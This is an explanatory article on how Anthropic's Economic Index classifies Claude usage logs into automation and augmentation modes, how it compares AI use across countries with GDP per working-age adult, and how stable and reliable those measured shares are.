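# Measuring AI use across countries from usage logs: automation, augmentation and GDP per capita

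## What are usage logs, and why compare them with national income?

Companies that offer AI chatbots keep usage logs, which record what customers ask for and what the software returns. Since February 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has sorted samples of its logs by the kind of work and by how much of it the user hands over. It publishes the totals in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. In September 2025 it added a breakdown by country, and *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude use with national income. The report found that people in richer countries use Claude more, and that people in countries with more use per person hand over a smaller share of their tasks.

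Usage logs are one of the few ways economists can track a technology's spread through more than 150 countries within months of its arrival. Their obvious weakness is that the company selling the product also measures its use.

### What a usage log holds

Raw usage logs contain the text of each conversation, which Anthropic does not publish. Instead, it has Claude label a sample of conversations using Clio, a tool that releases only counts for groups. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), written for the first edition of the Index, includes a task only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts matched it. The public therefore sees tables showing, for example, the percentage of Claude.ai conversations that concern debugging or the percentage that come from Brazil (3.7% in August 2025).

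The unit in those tables is usually a conversation. A hundred conversations can come from one person or from a hundred, so the count alone does not show whether a country has a few heavy users or many occasional ones.

Anthropic's logs come from two main channels. Claude.ai is the consumer chat product, where a person types a request and reads the reply. The first-party API is Anthropic's own programming interface for building Claude into software. Its customers, according to Anthropic, tend to be businesses and developers. They pay per token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), while chat subscribers pay a monthly fee. API customers' own programs send the requests, so a firm's billing-support system, for example, can use Claude without a person reading the replies. As might be expected, 77% of the API records sampled for the September 2025 edition counted as automation, meaning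 that the customer handed over the task with little involvement, compared with about half of Claude.ai conversations.

The records also differ in how much work each one covers. Anthropic (2026) explained in the March 2026 edition that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a piece of programming into many small API calls, and that the classifier labels each call as a separate task. One percent of API records therefore does not represent the same amount of work as one percent of chat conversations.

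For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic released country figures only for Claude.ai. The comparison with national income therefore covers only chat use, much of which is unrelated to work. In February 2026, Anthropic classed 42% of Claude.ai conversations as personal and another 12% as coursework.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this against raw data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a handful of AI laboratories hold most of the data on real use. Other researchers can use the laboratories' published analyses, which often address questions the laboratories chose, or public collections of conversations, which lean toward casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and the company collected the data for them.

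### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Anthropic describes conversations in economic terms using categories from an approach in labor economics that Autor, Levy and Murnane set out in 2003. The approach treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which can be performed by either a worker or a machine. A new technology rarely takes over the whole bundle, but it may take over some tasks and help with others. If the help makes the worker's remaining time more valuable, demand for that worker can rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) added that automation can also create new tasks. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, Anthropic's economists sort a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves alone, augments, automates or creates.

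Physical therapy is an example of how the approach works on real logs. Handa and colleagues found Claude.ai conversations that matched a quarter of the occupation's tasks, such as looking up research and preparing material for patients, but none that matched hands-on treatment. Saying only that "AI affects physical therapists" would leave out this difference between tasks.

The list of tasks comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It holds nearly 20,000 task statements written in general terms, such as "modify existing software to correct errors". Each statement belongs to an occupation, and occupations are grouped into broad categories such as Computer and Mathematical. Claude assigns each conversation to the statement that fits best. Anthropic can then report a country's task mix, which is the distribution of its conversations over O\*NET tasks.

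A match to a task does not identify the user's profession. Someone who asks about nutrition may be a dietitian or may just want to lose weight, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that asking how to make a basic omelette does not indicate culinary expertise. The list's American origin also makes it less suitable for comparing countries. Work that is common in Nigeria or Bangladesh but rare in the United States may have no good match in O\*NET, and the classifier would either miss it or assign it to the nearest American equivalent.

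### How logs compare with surveys and exposure scores

Before companies published their logs, surveys were one of the two main sources of evidence on AI at work. In the United States, Bick, Blandin and Deming found in August 2024 that 39% of working-age adults had used generative AI, and by 2025 the polling firm Gallup found that 40% of employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier. A survey with a representative sample covers every AI product at once and includes people who use none, who are missing from usage logs. But respondents have to remember what they did and fit it into a few broad answers, and few could say what share of their requests last month concerned debugging.

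The other source was exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Researchers have built them in different ways. Frey and Osborne (2017) labeled 70 occupations by hand and trained a statistical model to extend the labels to others, Webb (2019) looked for overlap between the wording of patents and of job tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues (2023) used language models to help rate individual O\*NET tasks. These scores exist for every occupation in the database, including those where nobody has tried AI yet, but they are forecasts, which researchers can check against usage logs.

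Handa and colleagues made that check with conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Eloundou and colleagues had predicted that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for 80% of US workers. In the Claude.ai data, about 57% of occupations showed use in at least a tenth of their tasks. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a share of workers and the second is a share of occupations, some of which employ very few people. The differences by field may be more instructive. Health care showed less use than the forecast implied, and science showed more.

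For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared the three kinds of evidence. It asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Their estimates were generally higher than the share of tasks observed in Anthropic's logs for the same occupations, and lower than the share that is theoretically possible. This order makes sense because Anthropic's logs miss whatever people do with other products, and the theoretical score is a ceiling. However, the respondents were all fairly regular Claude users and only 12% were women, so their answers are weak evidence about workers in general.

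Handa and colleagues argue that logs give "a more accurate and granular picture" than surveys do. It is fair to call logs more granular, but whether they are more accurate depends on the question. A log reliably records what people typed into one product, but it is a poor guide to who they were or whether they were at work.

### GDP per person and per working-age adult

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per capita, the usual measure of how rich a country is. GDP measures production, which differs somewhat from what residents earn. The gap is wide in Ireland, where foreign companies book large profits.

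Comparing GDP per capita across countries requires a common currency. Market exchange rates tend to make poor countries look poorer than they are, because rent, meals and haircuts cost less there. Purchasing-power adjustment corrects for this by converting currencies at the rate at which money buys the same goods in each country. Suppose a country produces $4,000 per person at the market exchange rate, and goods that cost $100 in the United States cost $40 there. Its adjusted GDP per capita is $4,000 divided by 0.4, or $10,000.

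The choice between adjusted and unadjusted GDP affects any comparison with AI use. Adjustment generally narrows the measured income gap between rich and poor countries while the gap in use stays the same, so each percentage point of income goes with a larger difference in use. Adjusted GDP is the better guide to living standards, but the unadjusted figure may better indicate who can afford a subscription priced in dollars.

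Appel and colleagues divide GDP by the working-age population (people aged 15 to 64) rather than the total population. A country that produces $20,000 per inhabitant produces $40,000 per working-age adult if half its people are of working age, but $30,000 if two thirds are. Young populations are common in poor countries, so the adjustment matters. It also gives income the same denominator as Claude use, which Appel and colleagues also measure against the working-age population.

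### Two findings and the question of catching up

In August 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude.ai use and India for 7.2%, the two largest shares. The ranking is very different per working-age person. Anthropic measures this with the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI), which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so 1 means use in proportion to that population. Singapore scored 4.57, Canada 2.91, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per working-age adult was associated with about 0.7% higher use per person.

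The second finding concerns delegation. Appel and colleagues calculated each country's automation share, the percentage of its conversations in which the user hands over a task with little involvement, and adjusted it for task mix because some tasks suit delegation better than others. Countries with a higher AUI still had lower automation shares. This finding links delegation to use, and it relates to income only because use and income are correlated. Anthropic's summary blurs this distinction by describing people in "higher-income countries" as more likely to seek collaboration. Both findings are also correlations across countries at one moment, so they don't show what happens as a country gets richer or takes up AI.

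Usage logs matter because they bear on an old question in growth economics, whether poor countries catch up with rich ones. Electrification and the internal combustion engine came with a large divergence in living standards around the world, but Kremer, Willis and You (2022) find evidence that poorer countries have begun to close the gap in recent decades. Appel and colleagues warn that AI could reverse this if the productivity gains are larger in the countries that use it most. Usage logs can't show whether they are, because they record use and not output.

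One reason to take the warning seriously is that an early lead in AI use may grow over time. In February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users, even on the same kinds of task. If this difference comes from practice, countries that start late would have fewer users, and those users would have more to learn. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had a poor experience may have stopped using it within six months.

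A chatbot, however, needs far less than electrification did. It runs on devices and networks that many people already have and requires no specialized training, so a late start might do little harm. So far the gap between countries has not closed. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 45% of population-adjusted use in August 2025 and 48% in February 2026.

It is harder to say how the delegation finding would affect low-use countries' chances of catching up. If delegating a task to Claude replaces paid work, these countries could see more displacement per unit of use. The International Monetary Fund has raised a related concern that workers in lower-income countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that let AI assist them rather than replace them. But delegation could be a gain where people would otherwise have had no lawyer or programmer, and the automation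 label covers both cases.

### Editions of the Economic Index

Anthropic had published six editions of the Index by early December 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic still said it had last updated the Index's data page on 26 June 2026, and the newest posts on its *Economic Research* page in early December did not include a later edition.

- February 2025: Anthropic (2025) launched the Index with the study by Handa and colleagues, which matched Claude.ai conversations to O\*NET tasks and sorted them into five collaboration modes.
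- March 2025: Anthropic (2025) updated the Claude.ai figures after the release of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- September 2025: Appel and colleagues added countries, US states and the first-party API.
- January 2026: Anthropic (2026) added five measures, using data from November 2025. Anthropic lists them as task complexity, skill level, purpose, AI autonomy (how much decision-making the user leaves to the AI) and success.
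- March 2026: Anthropic added user tenure, the time since a person signed up, with a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026.
- June 2026: Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, began to classify what each conversation produces, and linked survey answers to usage.

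## How is a conversation classified as automation or augmentation?

Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations, has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one, and adds up the answers. One question is about how the user worked with the AI, and the answer determines whether the conversation counts toward a country's automation share. Staff do not read the sampled conversations, so the comparison between countries can only be as accurate as Claude's answers, including those about conversations in Portuguese, Hindi or Korean.

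### Drawing and filtering the sample

For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic randomly sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from the week of 13 to 20 November 2025, and one million records from the first-party API. The chat sample covered the free plan and the paid plans for individuals, so it excluded use through employers' accounts, as did the first study.

Anthropic then removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible safety violations. An earlier Anthropic study by Handa and colleagues kept such conversations in its main analysis and removed them only for a robustness check. Anthropic infers a user's country from the internet address, so for the country figures it also drops traffic from hosting services and from virtual private networks, which hide where a person is. It left out the Seychelles because it found that much of the traffic from there in the sample week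 was abusive.

Anthropic reports that sampling by user instead of by conversation makes no substantive difference, and Handa and colleagues got nearly the same occupational breakdown when they counted accounts. But both findings concern large samples, and a handful of heavy users could still shift the result in a country with a few hundred sampled conversations.

In June 2026, Anthropic changed what counts as a conversation by combining chat with Cowork, a newer product that people use for longer tasks. That edition's figures therefore describe a broader group of sessions than earlier figures.

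### What Clio does with a transcript

In *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented Clio as a way to study conversations in bulk without human readers. They compared it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for overall but not who made each search.

In its original form, Clio finds topics without a preset list. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes the stages. Claude first writes a short description of some aspect of each conversation, such as the user's request, under instructions to leave out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards those with too few conversations or users. Finally, a model grades each cluster's summary for privacy from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details). The Economic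 Index publishes clusters of this kind as request clusters.

The categories for automation and augmentation are set in advance. Claude gets the transcript, a question and a list of permitted answers, and Clio treats each answer as a cluster, so minimum cluster sizes still apply. The measures that Anthropic added in January 2026 come from similar questions. Anthropic publishes the wording of its questions with the data, and Handa and colleagues printed theirs in full. The wording matters because Claude's interpretation of it determines which conversations count as automation.

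### Matching the conversation to a task

In the first study, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, began by judging whether each conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task. This test was lenient, and about 23% of the conversations that passed were not work, though most of these resembled a task from somebody's job.

The next step was to match each conversation to an O\*NET task, from a list too long for the model to process at once. Handa and colleagues therefore had Claude arrange the 19,530 tasks into a tree, with 12 broad groups divided into 474 narrower ones. For each conversation, Claude chose the best broad group, then the best narrower group within it, then a single task. The results looked similar when the researchers allowed up to three tasks per conversation.

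Claude labels a conversation's task and its collaboration mode in separate steps. Anthropic can then combine the two labels to report, for example, what percentage of debugging conversations fall into each mode. Any adjustment of a country's automation share for its task mix depends on this breakdown, so errors in the task labels carry over into the adjusted share.

### The five collaboration modes

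A transcript rarely shows whether Claude replaced somebody's work or made it more productive. Handa and colleagues therefore defined five collaboration modes based on how the user took part, which is visible in the transcript. The examples below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Mode | Counts as | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task with minimal interaction | Format this documentation in Markdown |
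| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports back what happened when they tried the result | My script gives an error; now it gives a different error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines what the AI produces | Draft a marketing strategy; good start, but add some metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | Wants an explanation more than a finished product | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has the AI check their own work | Is the logic of my database query correct? |

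Claude has to write two or three sentences of reasoning and then name one mode. If several patterns occur, it should choose the most frequent one, even if another covers more of the work. For example, if someone asks for a complete business plan and then asks four short questions about the terms in it, Claude would probably classify the conversation as learning.

The modes are closely tied to particular kinds of work. In the first study, directive conversations were mostly writing, with a good deal of homework such as geometry problems. Feedback loops were almost entirely coding, because programmers naturally paste error messages back into the conversation. Validation was the smallest mode, and nearly all of it concerned translation. A country where many people program will therefore have more feedback loops, and so more automation, even if its programmers use AI the same way as programmers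 elsewhere.

The five modes are Anthropic's own, and OpenAI and Microsoft sort their logs by other categories.

### One request, several labels

Suppose a baker types "write a letter to my supplier about the late flour", copies the reply and closes the window. This conversation is directive under the wording of the 2025 prompt, so it counts as automation.

If she reads the letter first and asks for a firmer tone and a mention of the contract, she is refining the AI's output. This is task iteration, so the conversation now counts as augmentation. If she instead sends the letter unchanged, then pastes in the supplier's reply and asks for a response, she is bringing in information from outside the conversation. This best fits the feedback loop category, so the conversation counts as automation again, even though she has spent more time on the matter than in the first version.

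If she instead asks what a good complaint letter contains, the conversation counts as learning. If she shares her own draft and asks whether it is too harsh, it counts as validation. Both are augmentation. But if she pastes the same draft and types "fix this", Claude would probably classify the conversation as directive, even though she has done just as much of the writing herself.

The distinction between task iteration and the feedback loop matters most here, because it separates augmentation from automation and because Anthropic has not described it consistently. In the 2025 prompt, the feedback in a feedback loop comes mainly "from the environment", as an error message does. The September 2025 and January 2026 editions describe the mode more loosely, as users automating a task and giving feedback "as needed". The June 2026 edition gives the example of a person who has an email edited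 and adds "make it more casual". Under the 2025 prompt's wording, that person is refining the output, like the baker who wants a firmer tone, so the conversation counts as augmentation. The example may only be badly chosen, but if Claude applied the looser description, many ordinary writing conversations would be classified as automation instead, without any change in what people do.

The classification doesn't capture what users do outside the chat window. If the baker copies the first letter into a word processor and rewrites half of it, the conversation still counts as directive. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured. The measured share could also be too high. If a tenant asks Claude to explain a clause in a lease and then decides not to pay a lawyer, the conversation counts as learning, a form of augmentation,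 although it has replaced paid work.

### Conversations that fit no mode

Claude may also answer "None". Handa and colleagues told it to do so whenever it was unsure or had too little context, with the instruction "Use 'None' liberally". They expected only some conversations to allow a clear answer.

Claude has rarely used this option. According to Anthropic, 3.9% of Claude.ai conversations were classified as neither automation nor augmentation in August 2025, and 3.0% in November. The five modes may cover nearly everything people do in a chat, or Claude may pick a mode when it should express doubt. The baker's "fix this" suggests that doubt would often be reasonable.

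This small remainder explains why the first study's result appears in more than one form. Handa and colleagues reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation, which add up to 100%. The January 2026 report gives 56% and 41% for the same period, and Anthropic's shorter summary of that report gives 55% and 41%. The later pairs leave room for conversations without a mode. Dividing 55 by the 96% that did get a mode gives 57%, so the original figures were evidently shares of the classified conversations only. (Rounding accounts for the difference between 55 and 56.)

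Even a two-point difference can matter, because differences between countries can also be small. Suppose 45% of all conversations are automation in each of two countries, but 5% of conversations get no mode in the first country and 1% in the second. The two countries have the same automation share of all conversations, but their shares of classified conversations are 47.4% and 45.5%.

The published files have two separate leftover categories. In Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release, "none" means that Claude found no mode that applied, while "not_classified" covers conversations that the privacy filter removed or that Claude could not classify. The "not_classified" share gives no information about how people use Claude, and it tends to be larger where there is less data.

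### Counting, and removing small cells

After labeling, Anthropic counts the conversations in each cell of its tables. A cell might be a country, a task, or a task within a country. Every cell must have at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Request clusters have higher minimums of 500 conversations and 250 accounts, presumably because Claude writes free-text descriptions of them, which could reveal specific details. An O\*NET task statement reveals much less because its wording is the same for everybody.

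For its country comparisons, Anthropic also requires at least 200 sampled conversations from each country. If a country's true automation share is 50%, a random sample of 200 will usually give a share between 43% and 57% by chance. The range is wider if a few people account for many of the conversations.

The privacy filter also hides more of the task mix in small countries. A country with 200 conversations can have at most 13 tasks that reach the minimum of 15, and in practice it will have fewer, since people's requests spread over hundreds of tasks. All its other tasks are grouped into the leftover category. Countries with many conversations, such as India and Brazil, lose far less detail. Any adjustment for task mix is therefore weakest for countries with few users, many of which are poor, even though it matters most for them.

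### Why API records look more automated

The classifier receives every turn of a Claude.ai conversation, but an API record contains only one prompt and one response. Customers' software sends requests one at a time, and Anthropic's data doesn't link them, so some records come from the middle of a longer session.

This affects the mode, because task iteration and feedback loops are patterns across several turns. Suppose the baker asks an email program with Claude built in for a firmer tone. The request may reach the classifier as a single instruction to edit a letter, which looks directive. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, compared with 32% of Claude.ai conversations.

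Most of that gap is probably real, since nobody is there to discuss a draft when software runs unattended. But the unit of measurement must account for some of it, and we can't tell how much from the two percentages. Anthropic could find out by splitting a sample of Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and classifying those. The problem doesn't affect the country comparison, because the January 2026 release still had no country breakdown for the API.

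### Automation is different from AI autonomy

A separate rating of AI autonomy, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), measures how much the user leaves Claude to decide. Anthropic illustrates the difference between automation and autonomy with a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, so the conversation is directive and counts as automation, but autonomy is low because the original text determines nearly everything about the answer.

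Conversely, if the baker asks Claude for a website and spends an hour adjusting it with Claude, the conversation is task iteration and counts as augmentation, even though Claude chose the layout, the colors and most of the code. In the June 2026 data, apps, games and presentations were among the outputs with the highest autonomy, while translations and calculations were among those with the lowest.

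Automation is far more common in API traffic than on Claude.ai, but in November 2025 API users gave Claude less autonomy on average. For example, a program that sends Claude ten thousand invoices and asks for the total from each delegates the work completely but leaves Claude almost nothing to decide.

The two measures can still move together. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. Across all kinds of output, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task.

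Anthropic's own descriptions sometimes treat delegation and autonomy as the same thing. In September 2025, before Anthropic introduced the autonomy rating, Appel and colleagues wrote that users were "entrusting Claude with more autonomy", citing a rise in directive conversations. That rise supports the claim that users delegated more, but it is equally consistent with people sending Claude more paragraphs to translate, a task that involves little autonomy. The distinction matters for countries because a high automation share can come from many small, closed requests, so it doesn't show that a country's workers let AI make their decisions.

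### How Anthropic checked the labels

Handa and colleagues tested Claude's classifications by checking 150 examples themselves. Anthropic's privacy rules limit what its staff may read, so they used conversations on which users had submitted feedback, which the company's policy allows researchers to open. They judged that Claude had chosen the best of the five modes in 90.7% of the examples.

That is a good result for such a fuzzy category. It may understate accuracy for the automation share, because confusing directive with feedback loop doesn't change the share when both count as automation. But a sample of 150 leaves a margin of error of nearly five points. The raters were also judging labels that Claude had already assigned, which tends to produce more agreement than labeling from scratch. And people who send feedback are probably unusual users, as Handa and colleagues concede.

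The raters also checked a second set of 150 examples to test the match to O\*NET. They accepted Claude's choice in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of single tasks. Handa and colleagues also had Clio group similar conversations into clusters, matched each cluster to a task, and compared the results with matching conversations one by one. The two methods agreed almost perfectly on broad occupational categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for occupations and only 0.47 for individual tasks. Some of this disagreement is harmless because many O\*NET tasks are near-duplicates, but it suggests that adjusting for task mix is safer with broad categories than with single tasks.

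The automation share also depends on which model classifies the conversations. Appel and colleagues found 49% automation when they classified their August 2025 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, but 45% when they classified the same conversations with the older Sonnet 3.7. The difference of about four points therefore came from the classifier. Anthropic switched models again for the November 2025 data, which complicates comparing the shares over time.

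To check the measures added in January 2026, including AI autonomy, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of a small set of feedback transcripts with a researcher's. For the API, it used internal and synthetic (made-up) data. It revised or dropped the classifiers that did badly and kept nine. It also found that for some measures, such as task success, a simple question worked better than an elaborate one.

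Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for these measures. Conversations that score higher on autonomy should involve more of it on average, but a score of 3.5 has no exact meaning. Anthropic offers some outside support for two other measures. Claude's estimates of the education needed to understand a prompt are higher for occupations whose workers have more schooling, and its estimates of how long work takes correlate with the time that software tasks actually took. Neither comparison tests whether Claude can tell task iteration from a feedback loop. The evidence for that is still the 150 examples from the first study, which an older model labeled.

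### Accuracy across languages and countries

None of these checks gives accuracy by language or by country. The 150 examples were too few to split up in any case.

This gap would be minor for a worldwide average. Even when comparing countries, some errors are fairly harmless because they shrink real differences without creating false ones. For example, if Claude misclassified 10% of automation conversations as augmentation and 10% of augmentation conversations as automation in every country, a true difference of ten percentage points between two countries would shrink to eight.

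Classification errors can create false differences between countries if the error rate varies between them. For example, two countries might both have a true automation share of 45%. If Claude misclassifies 5% of each type of conversation in the first country, the measured share there is 45.5%. If it misclassifies 5% of automation conversations but 15% of augmentation conversations in the second, perhaps because it misreads how people there phrase requests, the measured share is 51%. The data would show a 5.5-point gap even though the true shares are equal. If errors like these were more common in poorer countries, they could produce part of the pattern that Appel and colleagues found.

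This is plausible but unproven. People who write in a second language may keep their prompts short and blunt, and blunt requests look directive. In some languages, polite instructions often take the form of questions, which a classifier might mistake for learning. Validation consisted almost entirely of translation, so people who work between two languages are the most likely to have conversations that fall between "translate this" (automation) and "is my translation right?" (augmentation). These effects do not all push in the same direction, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

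Anthropic could test whether a conversation's language affects its label without reading any more private conversations. It could translate invented transcripts, or ones it already has permission to use, into a dozen languages and see how often Claude changes the label. If the labels stayed the same, that would rule out the crudest kind of bias, in which language alone changes the label. Translations would not reproduce differences in how people in each country phrase their requests. To check whether those differences affect the labels, native speakers would need to rate real feedback transcripts, ideally a few hundred for each major language.

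## How stable are the automation and augmentation shares?

Anthropic's country comparisons use automation shares from single weeks of Claude.ai data. The worldwide share has moved by up to eight percentage points between editions, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how people work. The table shows the shares in four of the samples.

| Claude.ai sample | Automation | Augmentation | Directive | Feedback loop |
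|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 14% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | 13% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | about 33% | about 11% |

The first three rows come from the series in Anthropic's January 2026 report, and the feedback-loop column is automation minus directive use. The February totals come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 edition. The summary gives directive use separately for newer and more experienced users, and the 33% in the table assumes that each group accounted for about half of the conversations. That split also reproduces the overall shares of work, personal use and coursework. Anthropic's June 2026 report doesn't extend the series in its main text, so February is the newest row.

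Sampling error explains almost none of the changes in the shares. The last three samples each contained a million conversations, so the margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points.

Directive use accounts for the swings in the automation share. It rose by 12 points and then fell by seven, but feedback loops moved in the opposite direction, so the automation share rose by only eight points and then fell by four. Changes in coding work may explain some of this, since less debugging should mean fewer feedback loops. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3% by August 2025, while the share about creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%.

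The shares also depend on whether feedback loops count as automation or augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a paper on how language models change the demand for skills, uses Anthropic's data but counts them as augmentation. It reports 21.3% automation and 78.7% augmentation. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of its total, so the automation share would be 53.8% under Anthropic's own grouping. The paper counts 3,364 "task-level interaction patterns", which probably gives rare tasks as much weight as common ones. That would explain why feedback loops are so much more frequent there than in the table. Any automation share quoted from this data should therefore come with both the grouping and the unit counted.

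### The effect of changing the classifier

Half of the apparent eight-point rise in the automation share between January and August 2025 could be due to a change of classifier. The August share was 49% when classified with Sonnet 4 but 45% with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had used for the March 2025 edition.

With the Sonnet 3.7 figure for August, the series becomes 41%, 45%, 45% and 44%. The August peak disappears, leaving a rise of about four points in early 2025 followed by little change. This version is only suggestive, because Anthropic switched models again for November. If the November model labels conversations the way Sonnet 3.7 did, people delegated about as much in November as in August, but if it labels them the way Sonnet 4 did, delegation fell by four points. Relabeling the November conversations with both older models would show which is closer to the truth.

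Anthropic describes the November shift toward augmentation as "broad-based", meaning that it appeared across many kinds of occupational task. Appel and colleagues also found the August rise to be broad, and took this as a sign that people had changed how they used Claude. A broad shift rules out the explanation that people only brought different tasks. But it is weak evidence against a classifier effect, since a model more likely to label conversations as directive would presumably do so across tasks. Directive use still increased significantly when Sonnet 3.7 did the labeling, which is stronger evidence that the 2025 rise was real.

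Anthropic interprets the series as a trend toward automation that the August figure exaggerated. This interpretation is reasonable for January to November 2025, but the trend depends mostly on the first sample, and the February 2026 figure does not strengthen it.

### Who was using Claude.ai, and when

The automation share can also change because the mix of users changes. For example, if a group's share of conversations grows by ten points and its automation share is 20 points higher than everyone else's, the overall automation share rises by two points.

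New users are the best-documented case. In February 2026, 38.1% of conversations from people who had signed up within the past six months were directive, compared with 29.4% for people who had signed up earlier, according to Business Data Solutions. Including feedback loops, the automation shares were about 50% and 42%. Given that eight-point gap, a ten-point increase in newcomers' share of conversations would raise the overall automation share by only 0.8 points. Newcomers' share would have had to rise from zero to 100% to produce the whole increase in Claude.ai's automation share between January and August 2025.

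The February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, which brought in many first-time users. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, with more questions about sports results and the weather. More newcomers should have pushed the automation share up slightly, but it fell by one percentage point. A change in behavior, tasks or labeling must have outweighed their effect.

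School calendars can also affect the shares. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February. Anthropic found that the drop was 12 points in countries where most students were on break but only five where the term was under way. Two countries sampled in the same week can therefore be at different points in the school year, which distorts a comparison between them even though the classifier is the same. The direction of the distortion is unclear, because some students ask for finished homework and others ask for explanations. If coursework were 15 points more automated than other use, the seven-point difference between the two groups of countries would change the gap between their automation shares by about one point.

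The mix of men and women among users could have a similar effect. In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage data for its June 2026 report, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after accounting for occupation. If the gap held for occasional users too, a country with a share of female users 20 points higher than another's would have an automation share about 1.5 points lower.

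None of these effects is large enough to explain an eight-point swing, but several together could shift the shares by two or three points. That is more than enough to account for the one-point change between November and February.

### How much of the change is behavior?

Appel and colleagues offered two explanations for the rise in directive use in 2025. Better models may have produced good answers at the first attempt, leaving people less to correct, or people may have learned to trust Claude with complete tasks. They thought the difference mattered for workers. If better models simply expand the set of automated tasks, the people who do those tasks are at greater risk of displacement. But if delegation is a skill that people learn, those who learn it best may earn higher wages.

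Anthropic acknowledged in March 2026 that the tenure figures are evidence against its earlier hypothesis that people delegate more as they gain experience. Longer-standing users were more likely to iterate with Claude and less likely to hand over the whole task. But the figures compare different people at one time. Early adopters may always have preferred to iterate, and heavy delegators who were disappointed may have left. Following the same accounts for a year would show whether individuals change.

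Anthropic suggested that the automation share may have fallen in November because new product features encouraged collaboration. These features were file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customize how Claude handles a workflow. They could just as easily have encouraged delegation, since a person who can ask for a finished spreadsheet has less reason to build it step by step. The rise in augmentation came mainly from task iteration, which fits Anthropic's explanation but would also fit a slight change in where the classifier draws the line between directive and iterative conversations.

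Real changes in behavior probably explain part of the increase during 2025. After August, the published shares are too close together, and the methods too different, to show whether people delegated more or less.

### Automation in the API

The series for the first-party API is even harder to interpret. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation in August 2025. The remaining 11% fitted neither category, compared with about 4% of Claude.ai conversations. About three quarters of API records were still automation in November.

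In February 2026, Anthropic reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" and that augmentation had increased slightly. It shows the decrease in automation in an appendix chart but does not quantify it in the main text. If both are right, most of the lost automation cannot have become augmentation, and the share of records that fit neither category must have grown.

This would make sense if much of the new traffic consisted of fragments of larger jobs. The February API sample included Claude Code, which had grown to a large share of the sampled records. For example, a programmer might ask Claude Code to add a password reset page to a website. The agent may read several files, write the page, run the tests, find an error and fix it. This job would be one conversation with one collaboration mode in the chat product, but it might be 20 records in the API data, each with its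 own task and mode. It is hard to tell how the programmer is working with the agent from a record in which the agent only reads a file, so "none" would be a natural label.

Counting calls instead of jobs also gives more weight to jobs that take many calls. Suppose customers delegate 100 jobs, of which 90 are single requests to read an invoice and ten are Claude Code sessions of 20 calls each. The sessions are 10% of the jobs but 200 of the 290 records, or 69%. If Claude recognizes only half of the coding calls as automation, the published automation share would be 66%. It would fall further as Claude Code grew, even if customers still delegated every job.

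The sharp fall in API automation is not good evidence that businesses have begun to collaborate more with Claude. In the same sample, Anthropic found that two kinds of highly automated work had at least doubled their share of API traffic since November: sales and outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

Counting whole sessions instead of single calls would avoid splitting the work into fragments. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Neither "automation" nor "augmentation" describes that arrangement very well, and a classifier given one call at a time would miss most of the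 planning.

### Coding moves out of chat

Tasks in O\*NET's Computer and Mathematical category, which are mostly coding, fell from a peak of 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 36% in August and 34% in November. Their share of API use rose from 44% to 46% between August and November.

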